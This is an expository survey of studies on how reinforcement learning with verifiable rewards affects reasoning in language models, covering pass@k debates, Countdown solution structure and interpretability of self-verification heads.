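A pretrained model can usually solve a problem in several ways. Zhao and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning selects among them. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on a mix of mathematical documents and three sets of problems whose solutions are in formats that a program can recognize.

| Dataset | Problems | Form of the solutions |
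|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function with a fixed name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary prose |

They then trained the models, mostly with PPO, on school word problems from GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets used all three formats at first, but within one pass over the questions it wrote almost only TinyGSM code. Its accuracy rose most during this change. Pass@64 fell slightly toward the end of training, as expected if the model had lost some alternative ways of reaching an answer. A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference copy preserved some prose solutions and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same single-attempt accuracy.

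Models usually converged on the format that had the highest accuracy before reinforcement learning, even when it was not the most common. One model started with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and still converged on TinyGSM. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, the model converged on that format and its accuracy dropped. The initial shares of the two formats had hardly changed, and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate before reinforcement learning.

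Model size also affected the outcome. With all three datasets in its training data, the 1-billion-parameter model converged on prose. At the start, prose had been its rarest format, and TinyGSM had been its most accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to answer correctly in prose and that the smaller one relied on simple code.

If reinforcement learning only selected among existing habits, and each habit grew in proportion to its initial success, TinyGSM should have won in both of these exceptions. Perhaps the format that improves fastest during training can overtake the one that starts out best, though the experiments don't test this directly. Someone who had studied only the smaller model would have predicted the wrong format for the larger one, even though both had the same pretraining data. An experiment on whether small models prefer search to heuristics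 could likewise lead to the wrong prediction for larger ones.

Choosing a format does not explain all of the improvement. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on TinyGSM alone also improved. In the 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets, training on GSM8K questions raised accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems from 33.4% to 43.8%. However, the formats are ways of writing down a solution, not search procedures. The experiment is evidence about how reward selects habits, and it applies to backtracking only if reward makes backtracking more common in the same way.

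The loss of alternatives may also depend on how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and other public data, and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. At the checkpoint saved after only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Applying GRPO directly to a checkpoint also raised pass@32, but when they first fine-tuned the checkpoint on one worked solution per problem, GRPO raised accuracy and lowered pass@32. The models in *Echo Chamber* had seen millions of worked solutions during pretraining, which may have had a similar effect to fine-tuning. Researchers disagree more broadly about how far such results settle what reinforcement learning adds.

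Bansal and colleagues also found that adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining increased the gain from GRPO on competition problems. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its accuracy before and after GRPO but did not increase the gain. These results support the suggestion from the priming experiments that Qwen's advantage over Llama came from its training data.

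### The edge of competence

Reinforcement learning may also sharpen existing abilities on some problems and extend them on others. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by controlling how hard the problems were at each training stage. Their models had 100 million parameters and learned from synthetic word problems much like those in iGSM. A problem might give the number of lions in a zoo, define the number of elephants in terms of it and ask for the total. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty.

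They pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained it with GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every required step was also correct, so lucky guesses did not raise the scores. The table shows the results by test problem difficulty.

| Operations in test problem | Ability before GRPO | Change after GRPO |
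|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Solves nearly all within 128 attempts | Pass@1 rises, pass@128 does not |
| 11–14 | Solves some within 128 attempts | Pass@128 rises after training on 11–14 |
| 15–20 | Solves almost none within 128 attempts | Pass@128 also rises after training on 11–14 |

Zhang and colleagues call the middle range the edge of competence. Training in this range raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points and carried over to problems longer than any the model had trained on. Training on problems with 7–10 or 17–20 operations increased reward only slightly. Much of this is because GRPO can't learn from a group of rollouts that all succeed or all fail.

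This edge shifted with what the model had learned in pretraining. In another experiment, GRPO on problems with 11–14 operations helped most when the hardest pretraining problems made up about 20% of the data, raising pass@128 on the longest test problems by more than 22 points. The gain was smaller with more of these problems in pretraining, because the model had less room to improve, and also with almost none, because it had too little to build on.

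The gain on problems with 15–20 operations is strong evidence that outcome reinforcement learning can extend an ability, because the experimenters know that no earlier training stage included problems that long. The result shows the model can carry out a known procedure for more steps. A long search would also require this, but as with iGSM, the ability is not necessarily search.

### Mid-training and rewards for steps

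Another way to bring hard problems within reach is mid-training. Zhang and colleagues compared it with GRPO at equal computing cost. GRPO is expensive per problem, because the model has to generate several rollouts before it can learn from them. By their estimate, the equivalent number of mid-training tokens is

$$T_{\text{RL}}\approx\tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L,$$

where $N$ is the number of problems, $r$ the number of rollouts for each and $L$ the length of a sequence. With six rollouts of 2,048 tokens, one problem costs as much as about 20,500 tokens of mid-training.

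Both stages used mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations. For single attempts at problems of that length, spending 80% of the budget on mid-training and 20% on GRPO worked best. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, the reverse split worked best, and combining the stages beat GRPO alone by 10.8 points. At larger budgets, however, GRPO alone reached the highest pass@128 on the longest problems. Mid-training seems to make a model's first successes much easier to find, so it matters less when there is enough computation to find them by sampling. The same may be true of priming, which in some experiments made Qwen learn faster without raising its final score.

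Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding correct steps. They combined the reward for the answer with a score for the share of required steps the model got right:

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{answer}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{steps}}.$$

Rewards that included the steps raised pass@1 on the longest problems by four to five points, and a mix with 80% of the weight on the steps worked well. Some of this gain is unsurprising because the tests also required every step to be correct. Still, the gain shows that rewarding only the answers leaves some faulty reasoning in place.

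Rewarding steps would be harder for learned search than for these word problems, where a program can list in advance the quantities a solution needs. A useful search on Countdown includes dead ends, which a list of correct steps leaves out. The scoring rule of Zhang and colleagues ignores extra steps, so it would neither penalize a dead end nor reward the model for recovering from one.

### How rare a skill can be

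Zhang and colleagues also measured how much exposure to a skill a model needs in pretraining before reinforcement learning can build on it. They pretrained one group of models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and a small share of school problems with only two. They then trained the models with GRPO on zoo and school problems of every length, in equal numbers. Models whose pretraining data contained 0% or 0.1% school problems did not learn to solve longer school problems. With 1%, the models learned to solve even school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

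The 1% figure should not become a general rule. One percent of 10 billion tokens is still about 100 million, and the necessary share depends on what the examples contain. In a separate experiment whose school problems covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations, 0.1% was enough, and the models improved on school problems even when GRPO used only zoo problems.

*LittleLearner* (2026) found a firmer limit when it left whole subjects out of pretraining. It pretrained models on material filtered to the level of American elementary school, up to fifth grade. Fine-tuning and GRPO improved these models on the material covered in pretraining but gave them little ability beyond it, even when the later training included more advanced material.

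Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found that whether a skill is too rare to reinforce depends on both the pretraining data and the amount of reinforcement learning. They trained models, most with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit, and the player has a key and a hammer. The key opens a normal chest 80% of the time. On a few chests the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. The player sees the word "nothing" after every failed attempt and must decide whether to try the key again.

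This is about the smallest possible case of learned search, because a good player uses failed attempts to choose what to try next. The right choice is also known exactly. If a share $\nu$ of locks has changed, the probability that this one has changed after $k$ failures of the key is

$$\pi(k)=\frac{\nu}{\nu+(1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

For $\nu=5\%$, $\pi$ is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last move, the hammer succeeds with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so the hammer is the better choice once $\pi$ exceeds 4/9 (about 44%), which happens after the second failure.

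Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wrote the training games so that the player switched to the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$. The pretrained models copied this closely, giving the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. GRPO lowered the first figure to 10%, where switching was a mistake, and raised the second to 77%, where it was right, even though the key wins most games. In this experiment, rewarding the outcome clearly improved how the models used their failures.

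Results differed when switching was rare in the training games. If the player switched in about 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, most runs with small groups learned to switch. If it switched in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned to, and GRPO made switching even rarer. A run usually learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle in the test or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during GRPO, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general rule to try the other tool after the first fails.

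One number, calculated before reinforcement learning begins, predicts which runs succeed. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout switches and wins:

$$E=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-q_j)^N\right],$$

where $M$ is the number of groups, $N$ the number of rollouts in each and $q_j$ the chance that one rollout on puzzle $j$ switches and wins. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did.

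The formula explains why large groups can do worse. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues divided the same 102,400 rollouts into groups of 4, 16 or 256. Nine of ten runs learned to switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. Dividing the rollouts into groups of 256 gives only 400 groups. If 5% of locks have changed, the hammer can win in only about 20 of those groups, and additional wins within a group add little.

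More training also overcame the apparent barrier. With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs succeeded on the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, almost exactly as the formula predicted. A model that fails to learn a skill in a short run may therefore still be able to learn it, and a single failed run is weak evidence that it can't. Bansal and colleagues saw similar variation at 1 billion parameters, where some repeated runs from early checkpoints never improved.

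The figure of 35 is specific to this game, and it shifted with the learning rate, the optimizer and the model's size. The count would also be harder to apply to a released model, because an experimenter would have to find the rare successful cases before training. A program can recognize the use of the hammer as a single action, but backtracking can take many forms in ordinary language. The approach is still useful for planning an experiment, because a researcher can estimate from the base model's rollouts whether a run is long enough to give a rare habit a fair chance.

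## Measurements of which problems become solvable

Reinforcement learning may let a model solve new problems, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, which researchers call sharpening. The difference matters for learned search because a model that uses its failed attempts well should find solutions that its base version almost never finds. Most tests of this compare pass@k at a large k before and after training.

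### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. For mathematics, they mainly used the Qwen2.5 and Llama models from *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. At 128 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points on the Minerva benchmark.

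Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts, and after training it solves seven of them every time and the other three never. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 70%, while pass@128 falls from almost 100% to 70%. In a run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as pass@256 declined. Sampling more varied outputs from a trained model closed only part of the gap with the base model.

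They also argue that the trained models' solutions are not new. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved almost no problem that its base model could not. As a further test, they measured how likely the base model found the trained model's responses, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}.$$

Here $T$ is the length of the response, and $p_t$ is the base model's probability for the token at position $t$, given the problem and the earlier tokens. A low value of the measure means that the text is likely under the base model. The trained model's responses had values similar to those of the base model's own more typical responses.

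This is weak evidence about search, partly because it covers only two problems. Perplexity also averages over every token, so one decisive step can have little effect on it. If a 1,000-token response contains a single token that the base model would choose once in a million tries, that token raises the response's perplexity by only about 1.4%. A trained model could abandon a dead end where its base model almost never would, and the two responses would still have similar perplexity.

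The same training recipe does not always produce the crossing either. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Mistral-Small-24B trained with the same recipe outperformed its base model at every k up to 128. Small replications can also mislead. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and calls the result decisive. Those pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 solved problems out of 30, so the drop may come from a single problem.

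### What success at a large k can mean

If a problem has few possible answers, repeated guessing will eventually find the right one. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe a set of probability questions whose answers take only 30 values. Their untrained model reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 attempts, but picking among the 30 values at random would give 89% at just 64 attempts. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for the same reason.

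Guessing does not explain the result of Yue and colleagues, though. They read the responses that gave correct answers to school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of the base model's 25 such problems, at least one response contained sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, this was true for five of six problems, excluding one ambiguous case. The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a guessed program would have to pass a whole set of tests.

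Dragoi and colleagues propose an alternative, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of it:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau.$$

At $k=128$, more than 90% of the weight falls on values of τ below 2%, so the score mostly reflects problems a model solves very rarely. On mathematics tasks that differed from the training problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, and the version trained with GRPO solved 22.7%. At a threshold of four fifths, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%.

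These numbers confirm that training makes a model more reliable, which nobody disputes. The dispute is about rare real solutions, and a strict threshold removes those along with lucky guesses. Failure at a large k also doesn't show that a solution is out of reach. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%, and training on many similar problems gives plenty of chances to reward such rare successes.

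In Countdown, the answer is the expression itself, so a correct answer is always a valid solution. However, blind guessing can still achieve a high pass@k when k is large.

### Longer training and harder problems

*ProRL* (2025), an early reply to Yue and colleagues by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reported that much longer reinforcement learning does widen the range of problems a model can solve, especially on synthetic tasks where the base model starts out badly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to explain this disagreement in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. Primacy bias is a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first.

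One experiment started with a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, using data in which some digits were far more common than others. Further training with GRPO on an even mix of digits lowered this network's pass@k. The same GRPO training did not lower pass@k in a network that started from random parameters, so the drop was due to the earlier training.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on mathematics problems of different difficulty. The table gives pass@128 in percent.

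| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

The gains in the last row are tiny (0.2 points on MATH-500 is one problem), but training only on hard problems avoided most of the losses. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only run to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it kept rising on the problems that the starting model had never solved. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve old ones, and overall pass@128 showed only the net change. A model has less to forget on unfamiliar tasks, which would explain why *ProRL* found a gain there.

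A linear approximation around the starting parameters almost perfectly predicted the outputs of four models trained with reinforcement learning, but it failed badly for two models trained with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to make small adjustments to features a model already has, although these could still link existing abilities into a new procedure.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also reports gains on problems that the base model failed 256 times, though losses on other problems increasingly offset them. Such gains need a control because they could appear without any training. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and after that a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. A fair count compares the number of problems gained with the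 number lost, because chance alone would produce about as many of each.

The results may also depend on when in training they are measured. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a zero-RL run on a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept rising.

### A few examples from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, aimed at the problems from which GRPO learns nothing because every rollout fails. They ran three rounds of the following steps:

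1. Sample 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how soon a correct answer appears.
2. Fine-tune the model on teacher-written solutions to 20 problems, ten that it solves only after many attempts and ten that it doesn't solve at all.
3. Apply GRPO to a range of problems chosen to include enough solvable ones.

Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on three mathematics benchmarks, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The starting models left 538 problems unsolved in total, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models left 350 unsolved, so they must have failed on 38 that the starting models could solve. The gains outnumber the losses by too much to be due to chance.

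It is less clear that reinforcement learning caused the improvement. Each round included only twenty worked solutions, but these may have contributed, since Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model raises pass@k at every k. Some starting scores also look too low. A model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 in one attempt, probably because the prompt or a length limit kept it from using abilities it already had.

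The ordinary GRPO runs in the same study may be more informative, because large effects in both directions are lost in their average. Pass@256 rose from 12.2% to 36.7% for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 but fell from 73.6% to 55.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500. Outcome reinforcement learning can evidently expand or shrink the range of problems a model can solve, depending on the starting model and, as Zhang and colleagues found for problems at the edge of a model's competence, on how hard the training problems are.

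### Countdown solutions as trees

Pass@k counts solved problems but does not show what kind of solution a model has learned to find. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora classified Countdown solutions by structure. They turned each solution into a tree, with numbers at the leaves and an operation at each branch point, then replaced the numbers with letters and merged expressions that differ only in order or unnecessary brackets. This leaves 18 patterns for three numbers, 96 for four, 558 for five and 3,494 for six.

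The root of the tree is the last operation performed, and how many numbers fall on each side of it determines the tree's shape. In (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, the root is the multiplication, with three numbers on its left and one on its right, so the shape is [3] × [1], which is left-heavy. A [2] × [2] tree is balanced, and A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), with shape [1] ÷ [3], is right-heavy.

The usual puzzle sets contain some solution patterns much more often than others. Programs generate the puzzles by combining random numbers and operations and keeping results between 1 and 99. They can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. Addition and subtraction also give a result in that range about half the time, compared with about 5% for multiplication and division. In 10,000 puzzles from the *TinyZero* data, 18 of the 114 three- and four-number patterns never occurred. Two other generators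 exclude hard puzzles such as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24 because they forbid fractions in intermediate steps.

Park and colleagues chose each pattern first and then looked for numbers that fit it, creating up to 4,000 puzzles per pattern. When they instead trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the *TinyZero* data, it failed to learn most four-number patterns reliably. A model can thus score well on ordinary Countdown using little more than addition and subtraction.

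They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO only on problems with three or four numbers, giving 0.1 points for the correct format and 0.9 for a correct expression. The table shows pass@32 before and after training, in percent.

| Model | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers | Six numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42 → 100 | 0 → 93 | 2 → 68 | 1 → 41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 → 100 | 20 → 94 | 3 → 68 | 0 → 45 |
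| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 → 100 | 36 → 98 | 8 → 75 | 2 → 45 |

Training made the models much better at puzzles larger than any they had trained on, but they still didn't solve them reliably. A single response solved a five-number puzzle 36% to 46% of the time and a six-number puzzle 10% to 18% of the time. Since 32 attempts is a small number, the base models might still match the trained models if given more.

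A second experiment gave the base model many more attempts. Park and colleagues removed the pattern A ÷ B + C and 14 related four-number patterns from the training puzzles. They then sampled 1,024 responses per test puzzle from the 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after training. Each pattern had ten test puzzles, so the model had 10,240 chances to use it correctly at each stage. The table compares correct uses on those puzzles with all uses across the test.

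| Pattern left out of training | Correct uses, before → after training | All uses, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| A ÷ B + C | 127 → 5,631 | 1,335 → 5,705 |
| A ÷ B + C ÷ D | 24 → 7,159 | 914 → 9,897 |
| A ÷ (B + C) + D | 0 → 619 | 18 → 2,445 |
| A ÷ (B ÷ C + D) | 0 → 438 | 19 → 3,918 |
| (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D | 0 → 21 | 29 → 582 |

The base model could write these expressions but hardly ever wrote them where they were needed. An increase from no correct uses in about 10,000 responses to hundreds is hard to explain by sharpening alone. However, a puzzle built from one pattern sometimes has a second solution that uses another, so the model may occasionally have received a reward for a pattern that was supposedly absent.

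Variety in the training puzzles also determined whether small models learned at all. The 1.5-billion-parameter model tended to stop reasoning and collect the 0.1 points for format. It could recover if training started with 16 rollouts per puzzle. It did so in all three runs with a random half of the patterns, but in none of the three runs without right-heavy patterns and none of the three with only three-number puzzles.

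### The lookahead bottleneck

Right-heavy trees were the hardest for the smallest model. The next table gives each model's precision on four-number puzzles, meaning the share of its final answers with a given shape that were correct. It covers only subtraction and division, because swapping the two sides of a sum or product doesn't change the result.

| Shape | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
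|---|---|---|---|
| [3] − [1] | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| [2] − [2] | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| [1] − [3] | 73% | 76% | 86% |
| [3] ÷ [1] | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| [2] ÷ [2] | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| [1] ÷ [3] | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a "lookahead bottleneck". A model that writes A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) from left to right must commit to dividing A before it has written the bracket that makes the division work. For (A − B ÷ C) ÷ D, it can write the complicated part first and then choose the operation that follows.

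The figures support this account mainly for the smallest model. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy division is 16 points, while repeated runs varied by about 3 to 5 points. At 3 billion, the gap is one point. At 7 billion, right-heavy subtraction scores slightly higher than left-heavy subtraction, but runs varied by 12 points. Each average covers only two or three successful runs. The advantage of balanced trees is more consistent across model sizes.

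To test the explanation, they had a 3-billion-parameter model write its answers as nested functions, such as div(A, sub(B, div(C, D))). Each operation then comes before both of its operands, so left-heavy trees need as much foresight as right-heavy ones. Balanced trees remained the easiest, and the difference between left-heavy and right-heavy trees mostly disappeared during training, as the explanation predicts. However, this model's final precision had differed little between the two to begin with.

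They also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked answers to check whether the order of difficulty comes from the puzzles themselves. The table gives pass@32 in percent.

| Training | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 92 | 82 | 33 |
| Random wrong attempts, then the correct answer | 59 | 25 | 4 |
| GRPO | 100 | 94 | 68 |

The model that learned from answers alone mastered four-number patterns in the reverse order, with right-heavy trees first and balanced ones last. This suggests that the bottleneck arises when a model has to find solutions by itself. However, the comparison uses only one run and a looser standard of 50% precision, because fine-tuning taught the model few four-number patterns to the usual 80%. The failed attempts in the second row were random and unrelated to what came next, and learning to imitate them did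 harm, so examples of failure seem to help only when they are part of a sensible search.

The models' trouble with right-heavy trees also suggests that they search by proposing whole expressions and checking the results, rather than by building solutions one step at a time. A model that worked step by step could reach A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) by computing C ÷ D, subtracting it from B, and only then deciding to divide A by the result.

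### How far plain enumeration gets

A model that proposes whole expressions might simply be listing them. The size of the puzzle and the length of the response limit how far this can get. If $w$ of $N$ search paths lead to the target, and a model tries $m$ different ones in random order, its chance of success is

$$1-\binom{N-w}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m}.$$

A problem with three numbers has 48 possible paths, and a problem with four has 1,152. The table assumes 20 tokens per attempt, one winning path for a three-number problem, and three winning paths for a four-number problem.

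| Different attempts | Tokens | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 21% | 3% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 100% | 12% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 100% | 24% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 100% | 82% |

The models of Park and colleagues had about 1,000 tokens per response and solved 81% to 86% of four-number puzzles in a single response. Plain enumeration would need roughly ten times as many tokens. Even with attempts as short as ten tokens, it would solve only 24% within the same budget. Their puzzles are also harder than the table assumes, because they allow fractions and up to 2,304 different expressions. The models must therefore have chosen their candidates well. Enumeration explains much less of their success than it could for the Qwen model of Gandhi and colleagues.

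Measuring pass@32 would have hidden this, because an enumerator that succeeds in 12% of responses and tries a different random selection each time has a pass@32 of about 98%, as high as the best trained model's. On Countdown, accuracy in a single response of limited length is better evidence of skill than success in at least one of many responses.

The margin is smaller with five numbers, where there are 46,080 paths and room for about 100 attempts. If one path in 384 leads to a solution, as in the four-number example, enumeration would succeed 23% of the time. If one in 2,000 does, it would succeed 5% of the time. The models succeeded 36% to 46% of the time.

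Before training, the models did little better than guessing. Park and colleagues assume about ten guesses per response, which would solve about 9% of three-number puzzles with one solution among 108 expressions. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 10%. For four-number puzzles, they estimate that guessing would solve about 5%, but ten guesses among 2,304 expressions would solve only 0.4%. The same base model solved 2%, so it may already have been more likely to try promising expressions.

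### What guided search would look like

A model could beat enumeration without learning from its failures within a response. Good heuristics could put the right expression near the top of the list, and the model could then work down the list regardless of how each attempt turned out. A researcher would have to look at the order of attempts to tell these cases apart.

A useful measure is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed. For an enumerator with three winning paths among 1,152, this chance rises only from 0.26% on the first attempt to 0.27% on the fiftieth, and the enumerator makes 287 wrong attempts on average before it succeeds. For a model that tries its best ideas first and ignores the results, the chance falls as the good ideas run out. If a model uses its failures to narrow the search, the chance should rise faster than it would from only ruling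 out the paths already tried. The chance has to be compared across many responses to the same puzzle, because if puzzles are pooled, the easy ones are solved early and later attempts come mostly from hard ones.

Qin and colleagues studied a model trained to copy a fixed search procedure and counted the wrong endings it reached before each solution. Models that choose their own attempts would need a similar analysis.

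A more direct test would be to change the failures. A researcher could stop a response after five wrong attempts, replace them with five others of the same length, and let the model continue. Some replacements would be near misses that point toward the solution, and others would reveal almost nothing. A model that only enumerates candidates would do equally well after both, while one that uses its failures should do better after the near misses. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues were able to measure this in their game of locked chests because they knew the right response to every failure. In Countdown, a model might also reject candidates internally before it writes any. Its output would then look like a good first guess, and the rejections could be detected only in its activations.

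## What interpretability finds inside the trained models

Interpretability researchers look for the steps of a computation in a model's activations and weights, then change what they find to see whether the output changes. The most detailed study of this kind on Countdown traces how a model checks a result against the target, which is one step of a search.

### How a Countdown model checks its results

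In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with the *TinyZero* code. After training, the model always laid out its attempts in the same way. Given 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it wrote 40 − 14 − 20 = −10 and marked this "(not 28)". After three more attempts, which gave 46, 34 and 74, it wrote 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 and marked this "(this works)". Reinforcement learning often narrows a model's outputs like this. The consistent format helped the researchers because each verdict came at a predictable point, just before the model wrote "this" or "not".

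They compared the hidden states at that point for correct and incorrect attempts. They first used the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate layer's hidden state straight into the model's output step to show which tokens the model would favor if it stopped there. In the last few layers, the favored tokens included "SUCCESS", "yes" and "bingo" for correct attempts, and "not" and a Chinese phrase for "does not conform" for incorrect ones.

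Next they trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the verdict from the hidden state. The probes were usually more than 90% accurate after the first few layers. Each probe also defines a direction in activation space. Adding that direction to the hidden states could produce a positive verdict when the model hadn't found a solution, or a negative one when it had, so the direction causally influences the verdict.

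Lee and colleagues looked for the source of this signal in the two main parts of a transformer layer. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. In Qwen models, the feed-forward block is a gated linear unit, which adds thousands of stored vectors to the hidden state, each with a strength that depends on the input. The team picked the 50 vectors per layer that best matched the probe's "solved" direction, and many of these promoted words such as "correct" or "exactly". Switching them off in the second half of the model made the word "this" less likely, but it remained the model's top choice, so these vectors help to express the verdict but do not fully explain it.

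The attention heads mattered more. The prompt states the target, so a model can check a result by comparing the two. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 put at least 10% of their attention on the target when an attempt was correct. When Lee and colleagues switched these heads off on 300 puzzles that the model had solved, it almost always marked its own correct result as wrong and kept listing attempts.

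They then ranked the 33 heads by how strongly each head's weights would activate the "solved" vectors, and switched them off one after another. Switching off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to disable checking, and the activity of most "solved" vectors dropped to about zero or below. This supports a simple chain in which the heads read the target, the "solved" vectors respond to a match, and the model writes "this".

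Other ways of ranking the heads produced different small sets that also disabled checking, so the three heads are not the whole mechanism. The check is also narrow, because the model has already written the result by then and the heads only need to help match two numbers in the text. Many reasoning problems don't state the answer in advance, so a model would have to check its work on them in some other way.

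Still, the finding suggests a test for models that check their attempts without writing the checks out, such as the Qwen model that stopped commenting on its attempts late in training. If that model still uses heads like these, switching them off should make it keep generating attempts after reaching the correct answer.

### The same check before training and in a larger model

Lee and colleagues also looked for this mechanism in the base model. After seeing five solved puzzles in the trained model's format, the base model could solve others in the same way. Switching off the 33 heads again disrupted nearly all its checks, although this count includes cases where the model later corrected itself. Switching off only the three heads had less effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

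The first half of this explanation is well supported, since the base model clearly uses some of the same heads. The second half is less certain. The researchers chose the three heads using the trained model's weights, so a different three might work just as well in the base model. The experiment does show that the base model could check its results, but the examples in the prompt showed it when to check, so it's unclear whether it would have done so on its own.

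In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger model that learned from R1's outputs, getting a comparable effect required switching off 351 of 1,920 heads. Even then, the model mostly recovered. It would mark a correct result as wrong, then write "Wait", recalculate and accept the result. The larger model seems to have more than one way to check, and switching off nearly a fifth of its heads is too imprecise to locate any of them.

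### What reinforcement learning changes in the weights

Other researchers start from the difference between a model's weights before and after training. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, split the change in each weight matrix into components of decreasing size:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

For an input $x$, the largest component adds $\sigma_1(v_1\cdot x)\,u_1$ to the matrix's output, which is a multiple of one direction, $u_1$, set by how strongly the pattern $v_1$ is present in $x$. The researchers kept only this component in every matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change and added it to the base model. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the result was on average about 99% as accurate as the fully trained model.

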